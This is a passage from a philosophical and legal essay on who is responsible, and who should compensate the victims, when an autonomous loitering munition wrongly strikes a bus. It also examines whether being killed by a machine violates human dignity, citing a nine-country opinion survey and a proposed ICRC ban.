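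Kiener proposes instead that people can volunteer to answer for a harm, a lighter burden than volunteering for blame. They take on a duty to explain what happened, and perhaps to apologise, to ask how the victims are and to prevent a repetition. He compares this to a promise. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises matter partly because they give the recipient some authority, to insist on the promise or release the other person from it. Victims want a similar authority. If the officer in case 4 has taken on a duty to answer, the families can demand a letter or refuse it, whereas a letter the officer simply decides to write is a kindness. Kiener thinks giving the families this authority treats them as people with a say in what happens next, while an insurance payment alone treats the deaths like damage to property.

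Only people who helped to build or use the weapon can take on this responsibility, because an apology from a stranger might insult the families. Kiener suggests considering how close each person was to the outcome and how much their contribution mattered. The officer was closest to the attack, but an engineer may know more about why the munition classified a bus as a truck. So the officer could answer to the families for the decision to search that area, and the engineer for the target profile. They could accept this responsibility before the launch or after the strike. If the harm is severe and nobody else can answer for it, Kiener thinks someone involved may have to. He cites Adam Smith, who wrote that people regard it as "the highest brutality" to offer neither apology nor atonement.

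Kiener raises the problem that if the families' interest is strong enough to oblige the officer to step forward, perhaps the officer owed them an answer all along, and stepping forward added nothing. His proposal assumes, for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps exist. He has since argued that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. If that is right, the officer and the engineers already owe an answer, and volunteering is mainly a way of admitting it.

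War also makes it hard for the officer to explain to the families what happened. They are on opposite sides, and the army may forbid contact while the fighting lasts. An honest explanation would reveal when the munition's sensors fail, which the enemy would like to know. The families might have to wait until the war is over, or hear a partial account through a neutral intermediary.

Taddeo and Blanchard ask for more than an explanation. *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to them, says they would let armies use autonomous weapons only if some human being accepts responsibility in advance for actions of the weapon that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this acceptance a "moral gambit". They think it would be unfair to *assign* the officer responsibility for an unforeseeable attack on a bus. But people who choose to use a weapon knowing that it may do something unforeseeable can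 accept responsibility if it does.

The acceptance has to be voluntary and informed, so a lieutenant whose superior orders the launch cannot make the bet. In case 4 the bet would fall to whoever could have chosen a different weapon, and to the designers and developers who chose to build this one. The army would have to tell them the risks and keep records that let investigators trace each decision. Taddeo and Blanchard also require the weapon's effects to be non-lethal, which seems to rule out the munition in case 4.

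Kiener's objection to the blank cheque applies here too. If the bet was unreasonable, the people who made it are to blame for making it, whether or not they accepted responsibility. If it was reasonable, losing it does not make them wrongdoers. The gambit is more useful as a check before launch, because if no informed officer is willing to sign for a weapon, that is a reason to doubt the weapon. But the people most willing to sign may be the ones who worry least.

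### A crew with one aim

Miller thinks that people who act together can be responsible together. He describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb. Analysts study close-up drone video and correctly conclude that he is, a commander orders a strike, and an operator fires. Each does something different, but they share an aim that none could achieve alone. Miller therefore holds each of them responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The responsibility belongs to these people, not to the crew as a separate person.

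In case 4, the staff who planned the search, the commander who approved it and the officer who launched the munition shared the aim of destroying enemy trucks. They would answer together to the families, and to their own military authorities, for sending the munition over a bus route. The munition bears no responsibility. Miller argues that machines cannot share an aim with anyone, so adding one to the crew leaves the people as responsible as before.

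The engineers are harder to include. Taddeo and Blanchard object that the people who design, build and use a weapon often don't know what the whole group is doing, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for an intention they never shared. An engineer who wrote the recognition software years earlier may never have heard of the mission. Miller can partly answer this objection, because on his account people can also be jointly responsible for failing to do something. If the engineers and testers had a shared duty to test the munition on buses and none of them did, they are jointly responsible for that failure, whatever they knew about the mission.

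Miller also points out that institutions can create new responsibilities. If the army sets up a post whose holder must check, before each launch, which civilian vehicles have recently carried troops, whoever accepts the post takes on that duty, and if the check fails, there is somebody whose job it was. This can close a responsibility gap in advance without a new theory of blame. Miller would also consider criminal liability for a whole unit, including members who failed to stop or report the others. He limits this to members who were themselves culpable, so it would not apply to a unit in which everybody did their job.

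### What a prosecutor would have to prove

None of this puts anyone on trial or gives the families a legal claim. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for what war does to them, and that nobody is liable for harm that was unintended and lawful. A trial or a claim would require someone to have broken the law.

The Nuremberg judges insisted that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". According to Human Rights Watch (2015), punishing the guilty person deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing that person condemned, and discourages them from blaming a whole people. International humanitarian law requires states to hold individuals to account for grave breaches, its most serious violations.

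Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) separates the factual chain of events that led to a death from the question of who ought to bear legal responsibility for it. To establish responsibility, a prosecutor must prove both that a person's act led to the death and that the person acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. The second is difficult to prove when the attack resulted from machine learning, a misread sensor or a malfunction.

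Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of a war crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the Court has taken to mean virtual certainty. But in the *Blaškić* case in 2000, trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for grave breaches. The ICRC takes a similar view in its commentary on the 1977 protocols. It considers an attacker to be acting wilfully if he accepts that a result may happen, even if he is not certain that it will. It excludes ordinary negligence, though it thinks that armies should at least discipline a soldier who culpably fails to seek precise information.

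The difference would matter in case 4 if the officer had known the risk. Under the invented figures used earlier, many munitions searching the area had about a 70 per cent chance of making at least one wrong attack. An officer who knew this and launched anyway would have accepted that possibility, so a court that recognises recklessness might convict. Under Article 30, the defence could argue that 70 per cent is far from virtual certainty.

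Suppose that a commander orders the same search every day for a week. The expected number of wrong attacks rises from 1.2 to 8.4, and the chance of at least one exceeds 99.9 per cent. The commander is practically certain that the munitions will hit civilians, although nobody can predict which ones. This knowledge alone does not make the order a crime, because every general in a long war knows that the army will kill some civilians by mistake, and the law judges each attack separately. But it weakens the commander's excuse that the weapon was unpredictable, because the total was foreseeable even if a single strike surprised the officer who launched the munition.

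Some lawyers would let courts convict people for negligence, and there are precedents. In 1921 judges in Leipzig convicted a German captain of negligently causing the deaths of enemy wounded. He had mistakenly thought his superior wanted them killed and had told his men so. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognise negligent war crimes. Crootof advises against following these precedents. War is full of fatal mistakes, and if negligence were a war crime, nearly every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutors would then bring either no cases or cases that looked political. It would also be odd to prosecute an officer for carelessness with a loitering munition but not for the same carelessness with a howitzer.

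Her argument is persuasive about war crimes, but armies could still punish careless officers under their own military law. And if everyone in case 4 was careful, nobody would be guilty of negligence either.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Courts can also convict commanders for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Every part of this rule was meant for human subordinates, which makes it a poorer fit than it first appears for an officer who sends out a weapon that picks its own targets.

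Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one because it has no intent, so there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The rule also requires effective control, which means the practical ability to prevent and punish crimes. Nobody can punish a munition, and an officer without a radio link cannot stop it in flight.

The knowledge requirement is also hard to apply. The Yugoslav tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", such as reports that a unit has been beating prisoners. When a munition destroys a bus, it destroys itself too, so the warning can only be about other weapons. It could cover every munition of that model, or only attacks on buses, or only that kind of terrain. Since each copy runs the same software, it is sensible to apply the warning to the whole model, at least until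 somebody has found the cause.

Courts have sometimes stretched the doctrine of command responsibility. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by his troops, without direct evidence linking him to the crimes, and the US Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 1946. Later tribunals have refused to convict commanders simply because of their position.

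A modern reform could replace "subordinate" with "autonomous weapon" and convict commanders who had reason to know that a weapon tended to make unlawful attacks and did too little about it. Crootof replies that this is negligence under another name. The American law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility" for the officials who acquire a weapon, if its tests should have revealed the failure. As a criminal rule, Corn's idea has the same difficulty, but it directs attention to the right people, because the officials who bought the munition had months to study its test results and the officer may have had only an hour to read a leaflet.

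As the law stands, Article 28 would make a commander liable in case 4 only if a human subordinate had committed a crime. If the officer launched recklessly, and a colonel had known that this officer did such things and did nothing, the colonel would answer to a court for failing to act.

### Paying without fault

A state can bear responsibility where no individual can, because the law treats the acts of its armed forces as its own. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) conclude that this rule applies equally to autonomous cyber weapons, since it does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the act. A state that breaks the law of war must make full reparation, which can mean restoring what it destroyed, paying compensation, or acknowledging the wrong and apologising.

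But the state owes compensation only if it broke the law. If the attack on the bus was a reasonable mistake after every feasible precaution, the state can argue that it owes nothing. Crootof's proposal is meant to help people like these families. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, whether or not it was also a crime. Crootof uses "war torts" to mean serious violations of the law of war for which a state must pay, even if no individual is guilty. She would make states strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do, so the families would have to show that the munition destroyed the bus, but not that anybody was careless.

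Domestic courts already apply strict liability to people who keep dangerous animals, and the reasons for doing so apply well to autonomous weapons. Outsiders can hardly prove which engineer or officer failed, some danger remains however careful everyone is, and only the state that uses the weapon can reduce that danger. Crootof has since extended the idea beyond autonomous weapons to lawful harm to civilians in general.

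Strict liability would also give armies a reason to launch less often. Suppose, with another invented figure, that the state must pay $5 million for each civilian vehicle it wrongly destroys. Searching 100 square kilometres for six hours leads to 1.2 wrong attacks on average, which would add $6 million to the cost of the mission. Searching 10 square kilometres for one hour would add $100,000. The long search destroys 12 trucks on average and the short one 0.2, so compensation is $500,000 per truck destroyed in both cases. But if scouts have just seen five trucks drive into the smaller area, it falls to $20,000 per truck. Under a negligence rule, a careful army would pay nothing in any of these cases, so it would have no financial reason to wait for the scouts.

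Governments might accept a duty to compensate more readily than blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, but never admitted fault. It also paid about $32 million to civilians and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. By contrast, Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the losses of the First World War. Germans called it the war guilt clause and saw it as a national humiliation. Crootof thinks the clause would have hurt less if it had clearly been only about compensation.

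The families would still need a court. When Crootof first made her proposal, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. She suggested a special tribunal with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims who were too poor to sue or whose governments preferred not to. States that argued over the word "control" in Geneva seem unlikely to accept such a tribunal.

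There is also a moral objection to making states pay. A rich state might treat dead civilians as a running cost, since, as the legal scholar John Coffee put it, "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Crootof would keep war crimes trials for anyone who acts intentionally or recklessly, with payment alongside them. A narrower problem arises if only autonomous weapons carry strict liability, because an army could then save money by shelling the area with artillery, even if the shells killed more people. Making states pay for every kind of weapon would remove that incentive, but it would also make governments more reluctant to agree.

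However, a state can pay for harm without accounting for it to anyone. The families received compensation in the *Vincennes* settlement, but the Navy had publicly punished nobody. In case 4 the state could pay the families promptly and still refuse to release the test results, and the payment would not narrow the public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

### The person nearest the machine

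The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The crew failed to recover from a stall, but the stall warning fell silent when the stall was at its worst and sounded again whenever the pilot made the right correction.

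Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, writes about drone swarms in disaster response and warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless an organisation spells out who is responsible for what. Rules meant to secure responsibility can make this worse. Longo describes how a demand for oversight turns into an on-screen prompt that the operator must confirm, which leaves the operator formally responsible but with no practical chance to object. The officer in case 3 who approves a target every 20 seconds is in this position.

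States agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to a machine. That principle does not prevent this, because it does not settle which person is accountable. An army could satisfy it by printing the officer's name on every launch order. The voluntary schemes carry a similar danger. A superior can press a junior officer to accept Taddeo and Blanchard's gambit, and an army can give Miller's new checking post to a corporal with no power to delay a launch.

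To avoid this, whoever drafts such a rule should ask what the person it names could have changed. The officer in case 4 could have chosen a smaller area or a shorter search, and should answer for that choice to the commander and, if necessary, to a court. If the officer asked for a shorter mission and the commander refused, the record should show that. The engineers and testers, not the officer, wrote the target profile and measured its error rate, so they should answer to the army for the figures they reported. The defence ministry bought a munition that nobody can recall, so it should defend that purchase before parliament. The state should give the families compensation and an account of what happened.

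## Does being killed by a machine violate human dignity?

Suppose the munition in case 4 never encounters the bus. In its third hour it finds an army truck, the kind of target the officer sent it to destroy, and kills the six soldiers inside. They were lawful targets, so there is no crime to prosecute and their families have no claim to compensation. Many opponents of autonomous weapons still think the attack wronged these men by violating their human dignity, because a machine selected them in particular to be killed.

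Better sensors would not remove that objection. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, brought the subject before the Human Rights Council in 2013. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he treats whether machines can follow the law of war as well as soldiers do as a question of technology, which he expects to improve. He argues separately that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people, even if they would save lives. Purves and his colleagues also wanted an objection that would apply to accurate machines, but they based theirs on the motives of whoever kills, while Heyns bases his on what we owe to the person who dies.

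### Worth, rank and right

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person cannot be replaced, so we must never treat a person merely as a means to our ends. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, describes Kant's idea as the minimum that most uses of the word share. On this view dignity does not depend on merit or behaviour and nobody can lose it, so a weapon cannot take it away, as *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* points out. Critics who say these weapons violate dignity most likely mean that the attacker treats people *as if* they had no such worth.

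In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity, the rank of a nobleman or bishop, which carried privileges. In medieval wars, a captured knight could often buy his freedom, while his captors might kill the archer beside him. Waldron argues that modern law kept the idea of high rank and extended it to everyone. Dignity in this sense is easier to violate, because an attacker can refuse someone the treatment that goes with the rank.

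Dignity is also a legal right, though not everywhere. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises it and Germany's constitution calls it inviolable, but the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it. Heyns relies on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives every individual a right to respect for their dignity. The African Commission, which oversees the charter, interprets the right to life as a right to a dignified life. It also says that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control.

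### A human decision about each death

Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that nobody may delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process, and that a person has to determine that the killing is legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro thinks the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity already imply this.

Heyns makes a legal version of the argument. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, in war as in peace. Heyns argues that people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they cannot delegate such authority to a machine. A killing that nobody has deliberated about is therefore arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target. He compares it to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge may not consider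 the individual defendant. He also doubts that we would let a computer sentence people to death, even if lawyers could not tell its judgments from a judge's.

The comparison with a court is doubtful. A convicted prisoner is in the state's hands, and a judge has time to consider the case. The law of war lets commanders attack a soldier in a truck solely because he belongs to the enemy's army, as Heyns acknowledges. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not ask whether each man in it has to die, and nobody deliberates when the mine in case 1 goes off. If every soldier had a right to a decision about himself, most of the killing in the wars of the last century would have violated it.

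Heyns replies that somebody must deliberate at some level in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily over every shot. The battery's commander judged that this trench needed shelling this morning. The officer in case 4 judged that trucks in a large area were worth destroying sometime in the next six hours, which is a much less specific judgment about the six men. Heyns would ban anti-personnel mines even though he can imagine a lawful use, because he thinks the risk of abuse is too high.

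But this reply permits some weapons that select a person. Heyns imagines an important enemy commander in a building with civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful but would kill the civilians. A small weapon could instead enter, find the commander and kill only him. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the strike follows soon after launch. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes that some arguments from duty support particularly restrictive interpretations of human control, but Heyns's own interpretation is fairly loose. He can even foresee cases in which people only program the weapon and keep a real power to override it. So the claim to a human decision is a reason to demand meaningful human control, but it leaves open how much the officer had to know about the truck.

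### People as data

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first. Earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs succeeded by calling those weapons indiscriminate. Rosert and Sauer advise against relying on that argument again because engineers may one day build weapons that can tell soldiers from civilians, and because it implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe. They prefer to say that the machine reduces its victim, soldier or civilian, to "a data point in an automated killing machinery". Human Rights Watch uses nearly the same words, and Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanization" (*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization*, 2023). Several writers whom Perišić cites compare the weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain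 characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

Armed forces reduced people to data long before weapons chose their own targets. A radar operator sees a dot, and a submarine crew kills sailors it knows only as a sound. In case 3 the software puts each suspect on a list, and an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds knows hardly more about the man than the software recorded. If killing by machine is wrong because it reduces people to data, case 3 involves the same wrong, even though a human approves every target.

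A doctor also reads a patient's blood test as a row of numbers, and nobody feels insulted, because she knows the numbers belong to someone. Rosert and Sauer could say the same about the radar operator. They object that when a machine chooses the target, no one who understands death uses the data. That is a reasonable answer, but it returns to the claim that people must make the decision, and the use of data no longer matters much.

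A narrower point still holds, which is that a target profile fixes in advance which facts about a person can count. An officer with a list may overlook that a man is carrying a child, but a weapon whose profile contains only a rifle and a uniform cannot take the child into account. This is a good reason not to use profiles of people, but it has less to do with the six soldiers in the truck, because the munition's profile described a truck and included nothing about the people in it.

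### A relation between enemies

In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that killing can respect the victim as a person, if the attacker directs his hostility at what the victim is doing. A soldier who fires at a man throwing grenades at him responds to that man as an enemy. If he attacks the medic who would treat the man's wounds, he attacks something the man needs as a human being, not the threat the man poses.

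In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow builds on Nagel to argue that we owe even an enemy a minimal recognition of his humanity, which requires that a person decide to kill him and accept responsibility for it. When a machine picks the victim, it seems that nobody does this. Sparrow admits that the theoretical foundations for calling these weapons evil in themselves are weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but he still thinks they are strong enough to support a ban.

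The relation between attacker and target is already weak in much of modern war. A bomber's crew at 15,000 feet does not recognise anybody. Sparrow can say that the crew, or the staff who sent it, chose that building and could explain why. But the officer in case 4 could also explain the attack to the dead soldiers' comrades: their army was supplying the front with trucks, and the munition was there to stop it. An artillery commander could tell them roughly the same thing. Jenkins and Purves concluded that autonomous weapons show no less respect than accepted ones. Human involvement does not guarantee respect, since soldiers have burned, mutilated and humiliated enemies whom they saw face to face.

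Another version of the argument concerns what the choice of weapon expresses. Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines a university that has bought a derelict building infested with disease-carrying vermin. Nobody would object to sending in a robot to exterminate them. The critics say that an army that clears a building of people in the same way treats those people as vermin, no matter how accurate the robot is or how painless the deaths are.

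This explains the revulsion many people feel, but what an act expresses depends partly on custom, and customs change. In 1139 a Church council forbade archers and crossbowmen to use their art against Christians. Few people today would think a crossbow more insulting than a rifle. If armies used autonomous weapons for thirty years, soldiers might stop finding them insulting too. Leveringhaus warns against relying on what he calls the "yuck factor", since people can be disgusted by harmless things and not by real wrongs. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* examines the view that we should respect such conventional attitudes, and argues that governments could do so without banning the weapons altogether.

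### Nobody to appeal to

In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a badly damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a high decoration, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show that when human beings attack, the attack must be lawful and a person must also find it necessary and warranted in that particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second test. Their victims also cannot plead with anyone. Heyns concedes that people under fire rarely have a chance to do so, but he thinks the hope of mercy is part of what makes life bearable. He also thinks a world in which machines may kill would be bleaker for everyone who knows a machine could kill them.

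Heyns's argument concerns the same moment as Leveringhaus's defence of the soldier's power to refuse, but from the victim's side, and it has the same weakness. The bomber's crew was lucky that Stigler flew close enough to see the state they were in. The targets of a missile fired from 50 kilometres away have no such chance, yet few people think that long-range missiles violate dignity for that reason. A soldier who can spare a man out of pity can also torment him, whereas a machine has no mercy but takes no pleasure in anyone's fear. Many victims of massacres begged armed men for their lives in vain.

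A soldier has a stronger claim when he surrenders. From that moment the law forbids his enemies to attack him, whether or not they pity him. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its operators saw him and guided him to their lines. A weapon with no link to an operator would have to recognise the gesture itself. Sparrow considers white flags and electronic "surrender beacons", but neither would help a gravely wounded soldier who is alone and looks to a sensor like a man lying in ambush. An army that sends a weapon after people when it cannot recognise surrender or wounds denies them a right that everyone agrees they have. This argument needs no theory of dignity, but it would not apply to a machine that could recognise both.

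### Is the word too vague?

Philosophers complained about talk of dignity long before these weapons existed. Schopenhauer called "dignity of man" the shibboleth of empty-headed moralists, and Leonard Kahn also cites a modern critic who dismissed dignity as a "useless concept". Leveringhaus notes that both sides in the debate over assisted suicide appeal to dignity. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and Ariadna Pop, writing in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), both questioned using dignity as an argument against autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey reviews the dispute and grants that the word might help campaigners because it provokes a strong visceral response.

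Rosert and Sauer answer that the law of war already works with vague concepts, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is true, but courts and armies have spent decades applying those concepts to attacks, while the law's settled examples of dignity mostly concern prisoners, the wounded and the dead, and few concern soldiers who die fighting. Still, the vagueness matters less than critics suppose, because the claims about human decisions, data, respect and mercy are each fairly definite, and a reader can judge them without settling what dignity is.

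Some people reply more bluntly that the victim is dead either way, so it makes no difference who or what made the decision. Heyns points out that international law forbids some ways of executing prisoners, such as stoning, even where the death penalty is lawful, so the manner of a death can matter. But he also notes that in war the manner stays the same, because the same rocket arrives whether a person or a computer launched it.

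The six soldiers might not even share the objection. A lawful target gains nothing from a weapon that is better at finding him, but he might well prefer an accurate machine to a barrage that could leave him burned and crippled, or to a frightened soldier who might shoot him after he has dropped his rifle. A civilian in the next house would have even more reason to prefer the machine. A follower of Kant can fairly reply that dignity does not depend on preference, because a man who agrees to be a slave is still a slave. But that reply makes it harder to present the argument as a complaint on the victims' behalf.

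### Whose dignity?

Birnbacher thinks that only civilians could plausibly have their dignity violated by being killed by a machine, because soldiers take part in the war, know what to expect and can usually opt out, while civilians often cannot escape the fighting. But a conscript cannot opt out without risking prison or worse, and on Kant's view nobody forfeits dignity by becoming a soldier. Perišić adds that soldiers facing machines are the weaker party.

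Leveringhaus offers a better reason why soldiers are a hard case. He considers a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, and another who bombs a munitions factory knowing that some nearby civilians will die. The first pilot uses the civilians as a means, but the second does not, because his plan would work just as well if nobody were near the factory. An officer who programs an autonomous weapon to kill civilians does the same as the first pilot, so the order violates their dignity whatever kind of weapon is used. Soldiers, however, have no moral claim against attack during combat, and states already use them as instruments. Leveringhaus therefore finds it hard to say conclusively whether an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers violates their dignity.

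The dignity argument may be stronger when applied to the side that uses the weapons. Heyns holds that dignity includes making moral choices and answering for them, and that people give this up when machines kill in their name. He notes that those who have fought pass the burden of killing on to their children and grandchildren, and fears that there will be less reason to prevent wars if nobody bears it. Rosert and Sauer worry that a society will lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its soldiers are burdened with killing. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who kill as well as those who die, and that killing by authorised routine makes this worse.

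These are predictions about how people will behave, and nobody has yet tested them on a society that fights this way. They also conflict with the humane argument that machines would spare soldiers the psychological damage of killing. An army can hardly want its soldiers to suffer so that the public stays sensitive to killing. But the worry does not depend on trauma, because someone can know they ordered deaths, and have to explain them, without being traumatized. The officer in case 4 may never learn that the munition found a truck, but an army could require officers to find out.

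### Can lives saved outweigh it?

The strongest challenge to the dignity argument is Arkin's hope that machines will kill fewer civilians. In Danaher's hypothetical example, a machine makes 150 fewer wrong attacks per 1,000 than a human soldier. Anyone who treats dignity as an absolute bar to using the machine has to accept those 150 additional wrong attacks.

Heyns accepts that protecting rights and dignity can mean giving up measures that might save lives. He notes that human rights law forbids torture even if it would reveal where a bomb is, and limits mass surveillance even where it would expose a plot. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. The court did so partly because killing the passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' dignity.

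The ruling supports his argument less than he suggests. The court was protecting innocent passengers. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers aboard, since the state would then be holding them to the consequences of their own conduct. Enemy soldiers are closer to those attackers than to the passengers, though many soldiers did not choose to fight. The comparison with torture is similarly flawed, because a state that refrains from torture leaves the prisoner unharmed, while an army that gives up autonomous weapons will probably attack the same soldiers by other means.

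Leonard Kahn argues that dignity can require the use of these weapons. He imagines an officer who must capture a position to win a just war. The only available soldiers would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has advanced machines that reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities by the enemy. He extends this to an officer with well-behaved soldiers, if the machines are more reliable still. He assumes for the sake of argument that such machines express contempt for the enemy, but he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and slavery violate, from non-basic dignity. He says that failing to protect civilians violates basic dignity, but that contempt for a combatant does not, because it does not by itself stop anyone from living a self-directed life.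 In his view, protecting anybody's basic dignity takes priority over protecting non-basic dignity.

This ranking would justify too much. Suppose that mutilating the bodies of dead soldiers would frighten the enemy into retreating and so save one civilian. The mutilation expresses contempt but cannot stop the dead from living as they choose, so Kahn's rule would seem to require it. The law of war forbids it without exception, and most soldiers would be appalled. Kahn's examples still show that an absolute ban is hard to defend, because the civilians whom the better weapon would save have dignity too. It is more plausible that disrespect for enemy soldiers counts against using a weapon, but that a large and well-proven saving of lives could outweigh it. No army has yet proved that its weapons would save lives in this way.

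Heyns also has a reply that does not depend on an absolute bar. He would judge the general practice rather than each attack, because a weapon that is acceptable in one building may be misused in a hundred others. He would give up its advantages in the rare good case if allowing it would lead to widespread abuse. This is an ordinary argument for strict rules, and it needs evidence that the abuse would occur.

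### Humanity and public conscience

The Martens Clause can bring dignity into the law without a new treaty, because it appeals to humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies the clause to "civilians and combatants", which counts against Birnbacher's idea that only civilians matter. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but their opponents argue that this does not make the weapons lawful. They say that killing by algorithm offends against humanity because it denies people's dignity, and that widespread revulsion at it shows what the public conscience dictates.

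Lawyers disagree about how much force the Martens clause has. Some read it only as a reminder to states that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Others think it allows the principles of humanity and public conscience to make a weapon unlawful by themselves. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology, but in the same opinion it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Since the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to outlaw a loitering munition.

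Rosert and Sauer think the clause is better used as a reason for governments to write *new* law, though they fear that invoking something so controversial draws campaigners back into legal disputes. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, describes a deeper division between those who would adapt legal and ethical norms to keep ahead in weapons technology and those who hold that the fundamental principles are not open to reinterpretation.

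### What people in nine countries think

An opinion survey can test the claim that people everywhere reject these weapons, though it cannot establish what conscience dictates. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned them online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, using quotas for age, sex and region so that each sample resembled the country's internet users.

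Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4. They rated how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. They also rated how appropriate several military uses of AI would be, including an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

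| Country | Machines should never decide | Lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable | Autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
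| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 |

Respondents in every country strongly agreed that machines should never decide. The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in each country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, respondents endorsed a moral rule and, on average, mildly accepted a system that seems to break it.

The wording explains part of this. The system is for defence, and "enemy units" might be missiles or tanks, so some participants may have pictured something like the ship's gun in case 2. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. The ratings also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France 28.5 per cent said they could not judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Strong opponents of lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating, so the last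 column may make the public look somewhat more accepting than it is.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that people one standard deviation more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, other things being equal. People one standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society rated it 0.74 points higher. Principled opposition was almost unrelated to support for military AI as a whole.

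The survey did not ask about dignity, so it cannot show that people object to autonomous weapons because of dignity. It also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine. It does suggest that the public believes humans should control killing, but it weakens the stronger claim that the public conscience condemns every autonomous weapon. Earlier polls cited by Rosert and Sauer found 55 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Germans opposed, but those polls asked less specific questions.

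### A ban on weapons that target people

At the G7 summit in June 2024, Pope Francis put the dignity objection simply, telling heads of government that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines with that power "morally repugnant" and wants international law to prohibit them.

The ICRC has drafted a narrower prohibition. In August 2026 it proposed that the Group of Governmental Experts add a paragraph banning, in all circumstances, the development and use of autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording echoes the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which defines them by the same three triggers.

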